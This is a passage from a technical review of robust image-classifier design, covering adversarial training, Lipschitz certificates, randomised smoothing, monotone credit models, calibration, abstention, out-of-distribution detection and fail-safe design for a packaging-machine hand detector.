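Among the four small networks, the two CNNs are 9 points apart and the two transformers 6, while the best CNN beats the best transformer by only 2.4. Even that gap may come from differences in training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four newer robust ImageNet classifiers, two CNNs and two transformers, whose training also differed. One of the CNNs, a ResNet-101, had a shorter training schedule with SGD, while the other three had 300 passes over the data with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, and stronger alteration of the training images. A ranking of these four would therefore partly reflect their training schedules.

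The training method can determine whether a transformer becomes robust at all. Fast adversarial training in *RobArch* gave no useful robustness to a small Swin transformer or to ConvNeXt-T, a CNN that borrows much of its design from transformers. The researchers suspect that the optimiser and the learning rate caused this. *In Transformer We Trust?* also describes transformers as more likely to collapse during adversarial training unless the developer raises the learning rate gradually and varies the training images. A team that can do only a few short training runs is better off with a CNN.

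The case for transformers is stronger for distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers often misclassify, the review reports 28.1% accuracy for transformers and 6.5% for comparable CNNs.

Size also seems to help more against shift than against attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared existing vision models and found that the failure rate fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The paper calls its tests attacks, but they were random disturbances, masks, pasted objects, and corrupted or redrawn pictures, with no search for a model's weak points. The models also differed in their training data, so size may not explain the whole drop. Huang and colleagues gained only 1.3 points under PGD on CIFAR-10 by enlarging their improved network sixteenfold, from 4.3 to 68 million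 parameters. Size helped more on ImageNet, as the two RobArch networks in the table show.

### Evidence from ordinary training

Without adversarial training, extra depth can be a weakness. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) measured the ratio of the change in a network's output to the change an attacker makes to its input. In untrained 128-channel CNNs without residual connections, this ratio rose from 0.65 with 2 layers to 99 with 32, then fell to 60 with 64. In trained ResNets, it rose only from 781 with 18 layers to 847 with 152. Residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, apparently prevent most of the growth.

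The effect of depth on robustness also depends on the type of data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) tested neural networks of five depths that detect intrusions in computer traffic, and found that the deeper ones were easier to fool. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also found that depth affected robustness on traffic data, but it had little effect on handwritten digits. The paper attributes the difference partly to images having many more input values. A developer whose model takes a few dozen sensor readings as input should therefore not copy the depth rule for ImageNet.

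Robustness can also emerge during ordinary training. In many networks, a few internal values grow thousands of times larger than the rest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) links these massive activations to resistance to attack. A ReLU neuron switches on or off where its weighted sum crosses zero, and a small change to the input does more unpredictable damage when many such boundaries are nearby. For example, if a neuron has weights (0.3, 0.4) and no bias term, the values (1, −0.5) give a sum of 0.1 and lie 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 from the boundary. If the first value grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.6, and a small change can no longer switch the neuron.

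Fahradyan and colleagues saw massive activations and robustness rise together in small classifiers, a ResNet, vision transformers and language models. When they set the four largest activations in a small vision transformer to zero, the share of answers that stayed the same under attack fell from 40% to 22%. Zeroing four random activations left it at 39%. But zeroing the largest ones also cut clean accuracy from 72% to 59%, so it damaged the network in general and the test can't isolate the effect on robustness. Nobody yet knows why massive activations arise, so a developer can't set them by design. They also make quantisation harder, and a developer who suppresses them for that reason should retest robustness.

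### Letting an algorithm search

Architecture search uses an algorithm to generate many candidate architectures, score them and choose among them. Full adversarial training of every candidate takes too much compute, so the search needs a score that takes less. The survey *HERCULES* (2026) describes several approaches. RobNet gives each candidate a few rounds of adversarial training, RACL penalises an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, and REASON uses a robustness score that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

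NERO-Net avoids adversarial training during the search. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) presents it as an attempt to find robustness that comes from the architecture itself. Starting from NSGA-Net, the algorithm made random changes over 100 generations, gave each candidate up to 30 minutes of ordinary training, and scored it on clean accuracy and on performance under a single-step attack. Valentim and colleagues chose this weak attack because a stronger one would have reduced every candidate's score under attack to nearly zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them.

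After longer ordinary training, 48% of the winner's right answers survived the single-step attack, against 40% for NSGA-Net. Almost none survived 20-step PGD. After adversarial training, the winner did worse than NSGA-Net, the network it came from, with 40% surviving AutoAttack against 47%, although it had 26.7 million parameters and NSGA-Net only 3.4 million. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed different training settings. This is possible, but the score that guided the search still did not predict which network would be more robust after adversarial training.

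The order reversed when the attack was limited in the $\ell_2$ norm. Under a shortened AutoAttack, 71% of the winner's correct answers stayed correct, compared with 61% for NSGA-Net. The better architecture therefore depends on the norm in the threat model.

### Choosing at a fixed budget

A developer can turn these findings into a procedure:

1. Fix the number of parameters and the time per answer. Early stages work at high resolution, so moving blocks there can save parameters and still slow the network down. One of Huang and colleagues' networks with a narrower last stage needed twice the computation of the standard one.
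2. Train a standard network of that size at least three times, using the intended training method, to see how much the results vary by chance.
3. Change the depths and widths first, then the stem, the activation function and the normalisation. After each change, adjust the widths to return to the budget.
4. Keep a change only if the gain is clearly larger than the chance variation, and test it again in combination with the others. In *RobArch*, three changes to the widths reached 31.3%, 32.1% and 32.0% separately but only 31.0% together.
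5. Give the best two or three designs full training, and test them with strong attacks and under the conditions in the requirements, on pictures that played no part in the selection.

If a change to the architecture improves robustness but the gain disappears when networks of equal size are compared, that is a sign of a bad choice. Enlarging the filters in ResNet-50 from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 raised PGD accuracy from 30.4% to 34.7%, but it also tripled the number of parameters. *RobArch* compared two ways of enlarging a network from 46 million to 104 million parameters. The original network had a PGD accuracy of 42.1%, which extra channels raised to 43.8% and 7 × 7 filters lowered to 40.7%.

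It is also a mistake to choose an architecture for its resistance to an attack the system is unlikely to face. A worker who tries to fool the packaging machine's camera can't see the model's weights, and experiments on the choice of optimiser suggest that architecture makes little difference to attacks of that kind. If one design gains 2 points under PGD and another misses fewer hands through a dirty lens, the manufacturer should choose the second.

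## Architectures with a provable limit on sensitivity

Better depths, stems and activation functions make a network more accurate under known attacks, but someone may find a stronger attack. Some architectures rule out successful attacks within a stated distance of each input, because their structure limits how much the output can change when the input changes. This limit is the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, so a change of length $r$ in the input changes the output by at most $L \times r$. A developer who knows $L$ can calculate a certified radius with simple arithmetic. This is a distance around an input within which the model's answer provably stays the same.

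### From layers to a certified radius

All lengths here are Euclidean ($\ell_2$). A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function. The matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because setting negative values to zero never moves two values further apart. A ReLU layer whose matrix has spectral norm 2 can therefore at most double the length of a change in its input.

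A change passes through one layer after another, so the largest possible stretches multiply:

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\|W_j\|_2$$

Here $\|W_j\|_2$ is the spectral norm of layer $j$. Three layers with spectral norms 1.5, 2 and 1 give a limit of 1.5 × 2 × 1 = 3.

The margin $m$ is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, and the answer can change only when this gap closes. The most efficient way to close it is to lower the top score by some amount $a$ and raise the runner-up by the same amount. The gap then shrinks by $2a$, while the scores as a whole move a distance of $\sqrt{a^2+a^2} = \sqrt{2}\,a$. A movement of length $s$ in the scores can therefore shrink the gap by at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$. A change of length $r$ in the input moves the scores by at most $Lr$, so the answer can't change as long as

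$$r < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a margin of 2 and $L = 3$, the certified radius is 2/(1.414 × 3), or about 0.47. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing this radius takes only one run of the network, since the margin is part of its ordinary output. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.47 can move one value by 120 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2 steps each.

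The product of the layers' spectral norms is often far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the two are equal only when the worst directions of all the layers line up. Suppose one layer doubles the first input and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged and the true constant is 1. The certified radius is then only a quarter of what the true constant would give. In a deep network with ordinary training, such losses multiply across layers and reduce the certified radius to almost nothing.

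Knowing the true Lipschitz constant wouldn't give an ordinary network a useful guarantee either. Brau and colleagues examined how a ResNet-56 behaves near one CIFAR-10 image. Its margin was 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 to the image reduced that margin to zero, which implies a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100. A constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image. The developer therefore has to limit $L$ during training and make the margins large under that limit.

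### Keeping the constant small

Most constrained networks give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the whole network has $L \le 1$. Orthogonal weight matrices are the most useful for this; they rotate or reflect the input without changing its length. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the product bound becomes a meaningful certificate for networks with such layers. A 2×2 orthogonal matrix is a rotation or reflection set by a single angle, so training has one number to learn instead of four.

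Developers can impose the constraint in three ways. They can add a penalty to the loss that pulls each matrix towards orthogonality, but it competes with the classification loss, so the matrices end up only roughly orthogonal. They can also train unrestricted parameters and use a fixed formula to turn them into permitted weights, for instance by dividing a matrix by its spectral norm. The formula adds work to every training step, but with most formulas the developer can store the final weights and run the network at normal speed. Finally, they can use an optimiser that starts from orthogonal matrices and moves only among them. With two inputs, for example, it would change the angle of a rotation.

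Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, took the third route and trained networks with up to 2 billion parameters, whereas most earlier constrained networks had at most 32 million. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and possibly reverse its sign, so LipNeXt gives up the standard learned filters. Instead, it shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

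Attention is harder to replace. Its weights depend on the input, so there is no upper limit on how much it can amplify a change in that input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A network with $L = 1$ can still have margins close to zero, and its certificates are then correct but cover radii too small to be useful. Developers therefore use a loss that trains the network towards a margin of $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius they want to certify. For a radius of 0.5 and $L = 1$, this margin is 0.71.

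A low Lipschitz constant may improve robustness even when it is too large to give a useful certificate. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two small networks that both had about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with limits on $L$ of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the lower limit lost accuracy more slowly as attacks grew. But the two networks were also trained with different optimisers. The one with the lower limit used Muon, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Muon combined with weight decay puts a ceiling on weight norms.

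The constraint lowers clean accuracy, and a larger radius reduces it further. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' largest network reached 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% for a radius of 1. The redesigned ResNet-50 in *Robust Principles*, which has 26 million parameters instead of 2 billion, reached 62.0% after fast adversarial training.

The guarantee also depends on computing $L$ correctly. The usual method for finding a spectral norm, power iteration, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early and returns 1.8 for the layer whose norm is 2, the limit in the example falls to 2.7 and the radius rises to 0.52, which is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in the published code of GloRo, a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at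 a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on more digits than the code had left uncertified. Developers can avoid underestimating the norm by using a method that approaches it from above. They should run it on the finished weights, especially after low-precision training like LipNeXt's.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for any classifier, whatever its architecture. The system makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change many of their classifications.

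Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how small the change has to be. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Of all classifiers with that $p$, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. The boundary then lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the input, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The winning answer keeps more than half the votes until the attacker has moved the input that far, so the certified radius is

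$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is about 1.16. With $p = 0.6$ it would be only 0.13.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If about 99.1% of the 100,000 copies give that answer, the limit is 0.99. If the limit is one half or lower, the procedure abstains.

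Certifying one image this way took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a graphics card of the time. Using fewer copies lowers the largest certifiable radius. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the radius is at most $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000.

At 20 ms per picture, the packaging machine's network would take more than half an hour to process 100,000 copies one after another. Parallel hardware would shorten this, but is very unlikely to bring it down to the 100 ms available. A smoothed classifier needs far fewer copies if it answers without giving a radius. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture but abstained on 12% of the pictures.

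Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where a guarantee has to be absolute, but the risk is easy to reduce and is a less serious obstacle than computing time. In the example above, lowering the limit to one in a million reduces the radius by only about 1%, with the same number of copies.

Stronger noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the picture, so the noise level is a compromise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' clean accuracy was 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 44% with $\sigma = 1$. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose $\sigma$ for each input. The choice of $\sigma$ and the answer each have a radius within which they stay the same, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two. At radii from 0.5 to 1 on CIFAR-10, this method raised certified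 accuracy by 16% to 20% relative to earlier methods that adapt the noise, and it needed 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by treating the network as linear near each input. It reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), compared with 60.4% for an earlier method with the same type of noise. These figures depend on the linear approximation, so developers shouldn't treat them as equivalent to certificates from sampling.

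Smoothing is only partly a built-in safeguard. The developer usually trains the classifier on noisy pictures, and the weights keep the effects of that training, but the vote is a separate step outside the weights. Someone who copies the model and runs it once per picture loses the guarantee. In a Lipschitz-constrained network, the limit is in the weights.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

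Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right with a certified radius of at least the stated size. It is a lower limit on the model's true robust accuracy. Hu and colleagues give these results for LipNeXt and for BRONet, the best earlier network of this type:

| Data set | Radius ($\ell_2$) | BRONet (2025), clean | BRONet, certified | LipNeXt (2026), clean | LipNeXt, certified |
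|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 87.2% | 67.4% | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | – | – | 41.0% | 22.4% |

All of these results, except LipNeXt's on ImageNet, used extra computer-generated training images, which helped more than increasing the model's size. At a radius of 108/255, adding them raised a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters from 43.3% to 54.9%. Doubling the parameters then added 0.9 points.

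The nearest comparison with accuracy under attack comes from Yan and colleagues, who used a budget of 0.5, somewhat larger than 108/255 (0.42). On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network had 79.2% clean accuracy and 64.9% accuracy under attack. It withstood larger changes on more pictures than LipNeXt can certify, and it has 11 million parameters instead of 512 million, but its robustness is not proven. The 9-point gap between the two networks may arise partly because LipNeXt's certificates are too cautious and partly because the attacks missed changes that would have fooled Yan and colleagues' network.

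Smoothing does better than constrained networks at large radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it with an ordinary ResNet-50 to certify 37% of a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt. A developer who needs an answer in milliseconds has little choice but to use a constrained network, while one who can wait a minute per picture should consider smoothing first.

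### What a certificate is worth

Researchers have broken many defences that had looked strong in tests, and Cohen and colleagues present certificates as a way out of this cycle of defence and attack. No future attack can change the model's answer within the certified radius.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that the guarantee holds against every attack, but argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater than actual security". One reason is that a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that labels every picture "clear" has an unlimited radius but never detects a hand. A picture that a worker has manipulated to fool the camera can also get a certificate, which then only proves that slightly different pictures would fool it too. Certified accuracy deals with this on test data by counting only correct answers,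 but in operation nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

Cullen and colleagues also object that attackers needn't keep their changes small in the chosen norm. An $\ell_2$ certificate would need a radius of 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74, to cover every change of up to 8/255 per colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture. This is four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. A small rotation can change many values by much more than 8/255.

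The objection is decisive for the packaging machine. If fading light lowers every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by 100 steps, the change has a length of 152. The largest radius in the table is 1, and no plausible improvement will close that gap. A manufacturer who advertised the camera as "certified robust" would mislead the factory, even if every certificate was valid.

Certificates are much more useful when a model has few inputs. With four sensor readings, a radius of 0.47 covers an error of about 0.23 in all four at once. If the developer has scaled the readings so that an error of 0.23 exceeds the sensors' tolerance, the certificate guarantees that sensor error within tolerance won't change the model's prediction.

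### Monotonicity in credit scoring

Models for tabular data, such as loan applications, can have a different guarantee, called monotonicity. A model is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, can only move the output in one direction. A bank might require that a higher debt-to-income ratio never lowers the predicted risk of default, and that a higher FICO score (an American credit rating) never raises it. The guarantee covers changes of any size, not just those within a set radius.

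An unconstrained model may learn from a few odd cases that applicants with debt at 30% of income are riskier than those at 40%, and would then penalise an applicant for paying off debt. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) found the same kind of error in a model of Taiwanese credit card holders, whose predicted risk fell in places as their payments got later, and the monotonicity constraint removed it.

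Koklev used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. While building a tree, the software rejects any split that would give the group with more debt a lower risk. It also limits the values further down each branch so that later splits can't reverse the order. Each tree is therefore monotone in debt, and so is their sum.

Koklev measured how much the constraints reduce performance on five public data sets with three software libraries, using AUC, a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set with 829,347 training loans, constraining 3 of 8 inputs lowered AUC by an average of 0.1%. On one with 7,352 training records of Polish companies, constraining 41 of 64 inputs lowered it by 2.4% and raised the squared error of the predicted probabilities by 12.9%. A bank with plenty of data gets the guarantee with almost no loss in performance, but a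 small lender should constrain only the inputs it is sure about.

A constraint in the wrong direction can reduce performance far more than a correct one. When Koklev reversed the directions, one library's average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. A large loss may therefore mean that a direction is wrong. But on a set of 1,000 German applicants, even reversed constraints caused a loss too small to distinguish from chance, so a developer with little data has to rely on knowledge of lending to choose the directions. Koklev advises leaving inputs such as age unconstrained, because risk may fall with age and then rise again.

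The guarantee holds only if the other inputs stay the same. If paying off a loan also closes an account, and the number of accounts is an unconstrained input, the applicant's score can still get worse. An applicant who overstates their income will never get a worse score for it, so the constraint doesn't protect against false information. It also doesn't make the model fair. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) points out that a monotone score can still have different error rates for different groups, which the bank has to test for separately.

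## Designing the model to fail safely

Certificates and monotonicity limit how a model's output can change, but the output can still be wrong. The developer also has to decide what the system does when the model is mistaken or unsure.

Designing a model to fail safely starts with the safe state, the condition in which the equipment can no longer cause the harm. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines a safety function as one that brings equipment into a safe state or keeps it there. For the packaging machine, the safe state is jaws that are open and still. The jaws must be open because heated jaws that stopped on a hand would keep burning it.

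Some systems cannot easily reach a safe state. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), notes that air travel would be impossible if every safety-related technology had to fail safe. A packaging machine, however, can always stop, so its controller can let the jaws move only while fresh "clear" answers keep arriving. A crashed program or a cut cable then stops the machine, even if nobody foresaw that fault.

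### How sure the model must be

Abstention is the model's option of giving no answer and handing the case to a fallback. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe it with a classifier $h$, a confidence score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$:

$$(h,g)(x)=\begin{cases}h(x) & \text{if } g(x,h)\ge\tau\\ \text{no answer} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

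The right threshold for stopping the machine depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose missing a hand is 1,000 times as harmful as a false stop, and let $p$ be the probability that a picture shows a hand. If a false stop counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is $1000p$ for letting the machine run and $1-p$ for stopping it. Stopping is less harmful when $1000p > 1-p$, or when $p$ exceeds 1/1001, about 0.1%. An ordinary two-class model outputs "clear" whenever $p$ is below 50%. At $p$ = 10%, it would let the machine run with an expected harm of 100 units, compared with 0.9 for stopping.

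The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that among all the pictures to which it gives a 0.1% probability of showing a hand, one in 1,000 does. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Suppose training has made the network's raw scores twice as large as they should be, which squares the odds. A true probability of 2% (odds of 1 to 49) then comes out as 0.04%, and the machine keeps running. Over 10,000 such pictures, 200 would show a hand, so the total loss would be 200,000 from running and 9,800 from stopping. The machine would stop only above a true probability of about 3%, 30 times the intended threshold.

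Calibration is not enough either. If workers reach in 20 times a shift for one second each, about 1,000 of the shift's 1.44 million pictures show a hand, or 0.07%. A model that gave every picture a 0.07% chance of showing a hand would be perfectly calibrated but would never stop the machine. The Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI* gives the example of a detector that finds every female pedestrian and no male ones. A constant confidence of 50% could be correct on average and still be dangerously wrong for every man. The factory should check calibration separately for gloved hands, bare hands and each carton design.

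Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary figure, can hide these errors. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With 15 equal-width bins, a common choice, the top bin runs from 93.3% to 100%, so every hand probability from 0 to 6.7% falls into it. A developer who needs a predicted probability of 0.1% to be accurate has to check calibration in a much narrower band.

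### Repairing the scores

The most common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out examples. Dividing by 2 would correct the overconfident network above. However, it would leave the pictures in the same order of risk, so the factory would still have as many false stops at a given miss rate.

A model with 90% accuracy could reach 100% on the inputs it answers by refusing the tenth it is least confident about, provided it is always less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Real models fall short of this. Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly narrowed the shortfall. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed it most, because averaging changes which inputs get the lowest confidence.

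The developer can also use labelled examples to set the decision rule instead of relying on the model's probabilities. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes methods for choosing a rule whose error rate stays below a limit with high probability. For the packaging machine, the developer would lower the stopping threshold until the model met the limit on missed entries on one set of hand entries, then confirm the result on a fresh set. This works even if the scores are badly calibrated, but only while the pictures in operation resemble those in the sample.

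### Abstention when conditions change

Abstention would be most useful on unusual inputs, where confidence is least reliable. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a simple classifier on its output for four sets of satellite and aerial images, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

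Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, but confidence fell much less. Normally, refusing the least confident 10% of inputs raises accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to nothing as cloud increased, and for the most overconfident encoders, refusing inputs slightly lowered accuracy.

The standard fixes for poor calibration did little. After temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, the encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images still had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40 under moderate cloud. A Gaussian process classifier, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Choosing the encoder that was best calibrated on clean images didn't help either, because the encoders' calibration ranking on clean images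 was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud.

The clouds were synthetic and nobody retrained the encoders, so a network trained on pictures taken through a dirty lens might do better. But Rabanser and Papernot also found that abstention got worse on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and on cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini model changed only modestly when two thirds of a video's frames were removed. A dirty lens also removes evidence, so the packaging machine's designer can't assume that the model's confidence will fall as the dirt builds up.

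Theory seems to support letting a model abstain. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee accuracy under arbitrary shift unless it makes assumptions about the data or is allowed to abstain. But the abstention in this theory doesn't rely on a model's own confidence. One algorithm, Rejectron, looks for classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on the new data, and abstains where they disagree. It needs a collection of new inputs first, which a machine with 100 ms to react does not have.

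An operator could try to estimate from unlabelled pictures how far accuracy has fallen. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods of doing this on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained models. Some methods worked on synthetic corruptions, but none worked on all the real-world shifts. A small, regular sample of human-labelled pictures is a safer basis for deciding whether to take a model out of service.

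### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores how far each image departs from the training data, and the system rejects images that score above a threshold. Some detectors compute the score from the network's outputs alone. Others store averages of the network's internal values on the training data and measure how far each new image's values are from those averages.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 existing detectors with their own, DART, in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*. The familiar pictures came from ImageNet and the unfamiliar ones from five other collections. They tested clean pictures first, then applied 15 kinds of severe corruption to both groups. AUROC is the ranking score called AUC in the credit-scoring comparison, so 0.5 again means guessing. The last two columns give the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepted when its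 threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | Let through, clean | Let through, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.87 | 0.73 | 45% | 72% |
| ODIN (no stored training data) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 61% | 59% |
| ViM (stored training statistics) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 57% | 97% |
| RMDS (stored training statistics) | 0.91 | 0.51 | 46% | 96% |
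| DART (adapts during use) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 16% | 19% |

RMDS had the best AUROC of the existing detectors on clean pictures but was no better than guessing on corrupted ones. Corruption also moves familiar pictures away from the stored averages, so distance no longer separates them from unfamiliar ones. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found a similar weakness when only the familiar pictures had shifted. Fourteen other detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.69, while the paper's own method scored 0.80.

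DART keeps one running average for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar ones, updates both with every batch of pictures, and scores each picture by its relative distance from the two. In the main tests, half of every batch was unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues report that DART can cope with as little as 1% after a stable start, but its AUROC fell to 0.68 when they mixed all five unfamiliar collections. DART has the best figures in the table, but it is a poor fit for a packaging machine, which may go for weeks without an unfamiliar input, because DART would still divide every batch into two groups.

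Researchers also disagree about what a detector should reject. According to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), some hold that a model should cope with every change in appearance and that detectors should reject only new kinds of object. The paper argues that some changes make the task impossible for any model. For the packaging machine, the written requirements settle the question by stating how much dirt the model must tolerate before the lens check takes over. A detector that rejected every slightly dirty picture would be safe, but it would break the limit of one false stop per shift.

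### Two models with the same blind spot

Adding a second model would meet the requirement of at most 1 missed hand in 1,000 only if the two models rarely miss the same hands. Suppose each model misses 1% of hands and the machine stops if either detects one. With 18,000 entries a year, a single model would miss 180 hands, while the requirement allows 18. If the two models' errors are independent, both miss the same hand in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases, or about 2 a year. If half the hands missed by each model are also missed by the other, both miss about 0.5%, or about 90 a year.

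Adding a third model does not help when all three miss the same hand. Models usually share errors because they share training pictures, labelling mistakes or a camera. Combining one model's outputs from successive pictures has the same weakness, because the pictures differ little. In the 20 ms between them, a hand moving at 2 metres a second travels only 4 cm, and any dirt on the lens stays where it was.

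Lehmann and colleagues tested a weak form of redundancy by averaging five classifiers that all used the same fixed encoder. Averaging helped only partly under moderate cloud, and it made calibration worse for one encoder under the heaviest cloud. The classifiers could not recover information that the encoder had already lost. Similar overlap between ensemble members limits how well ensembles defend against attacks.

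Proving a joint miss rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 hand entries without a joint miss, or 20 months of normal production. Showing that two models are far from independent takes many fewer entries. In 3,000 test entries, each model would miss about 30 hands. Independent models would probably share none of those misses, whereas the pair in the example would share about 15. The developer should run this test before paying for a second model. The test should also count false stops, because two models that each cause one per shift can cause two together.

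A different kind of sensor is more likely to fail on different occasions from the camera. A light barrier across the opening where workers reach in reacts to anything that breaks the beam, including a hand in an unusual glove. It has its own faults, but few of them coincide with the camera's.

### A simple checker beside a complex model

A checker is a small program or circuit that can overrule the model. The IET expects many systems to need a layer of fixed rules that keeps the AI component within safe limits. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the idea to cars, where the ISO 26262 standard grades risks from A to D, with D the most demanding. The paper pairs a hard-to-verify AI component responsible for a grade D function with a simpler checker that engineers can verify to grade B. If the checker detects a failure, it triggers the safe state.

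The argument depends on the monitor catching the failures that matter, which is plausible when the safe limits are easy to state. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that estimates the position of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages. A rotor can't jump half a turn between two readings, so a few lines of code could catch many wrong estimates.

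No such rule can check whether a picture shows a hand, because the checking program would have to recognise hands itself. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, also note that conventional controllers may not handle image data reliably. On the packaging machine, a simple checker can confirm that pictures keep arriving, that the light is within range and that a printed test mark in the zone is still visible, but if all three checks pass, it will not detect that the model has missed a hand.

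### Which component carries the safety claim

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with safety functions and the evidence that they work. Its established standards do not cover AI, and according to ISO/IEC, some explicitly forbid its use. The 2024 ISO/IEC report partly addresses this by classifying AI by its role. At level A1, AI can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but may affect it indirectly. At level D, it is separated from the safety function well enough that it cannot affect it. Levels A2, B1 and B2 cover AI that only supports diagnosis or development.

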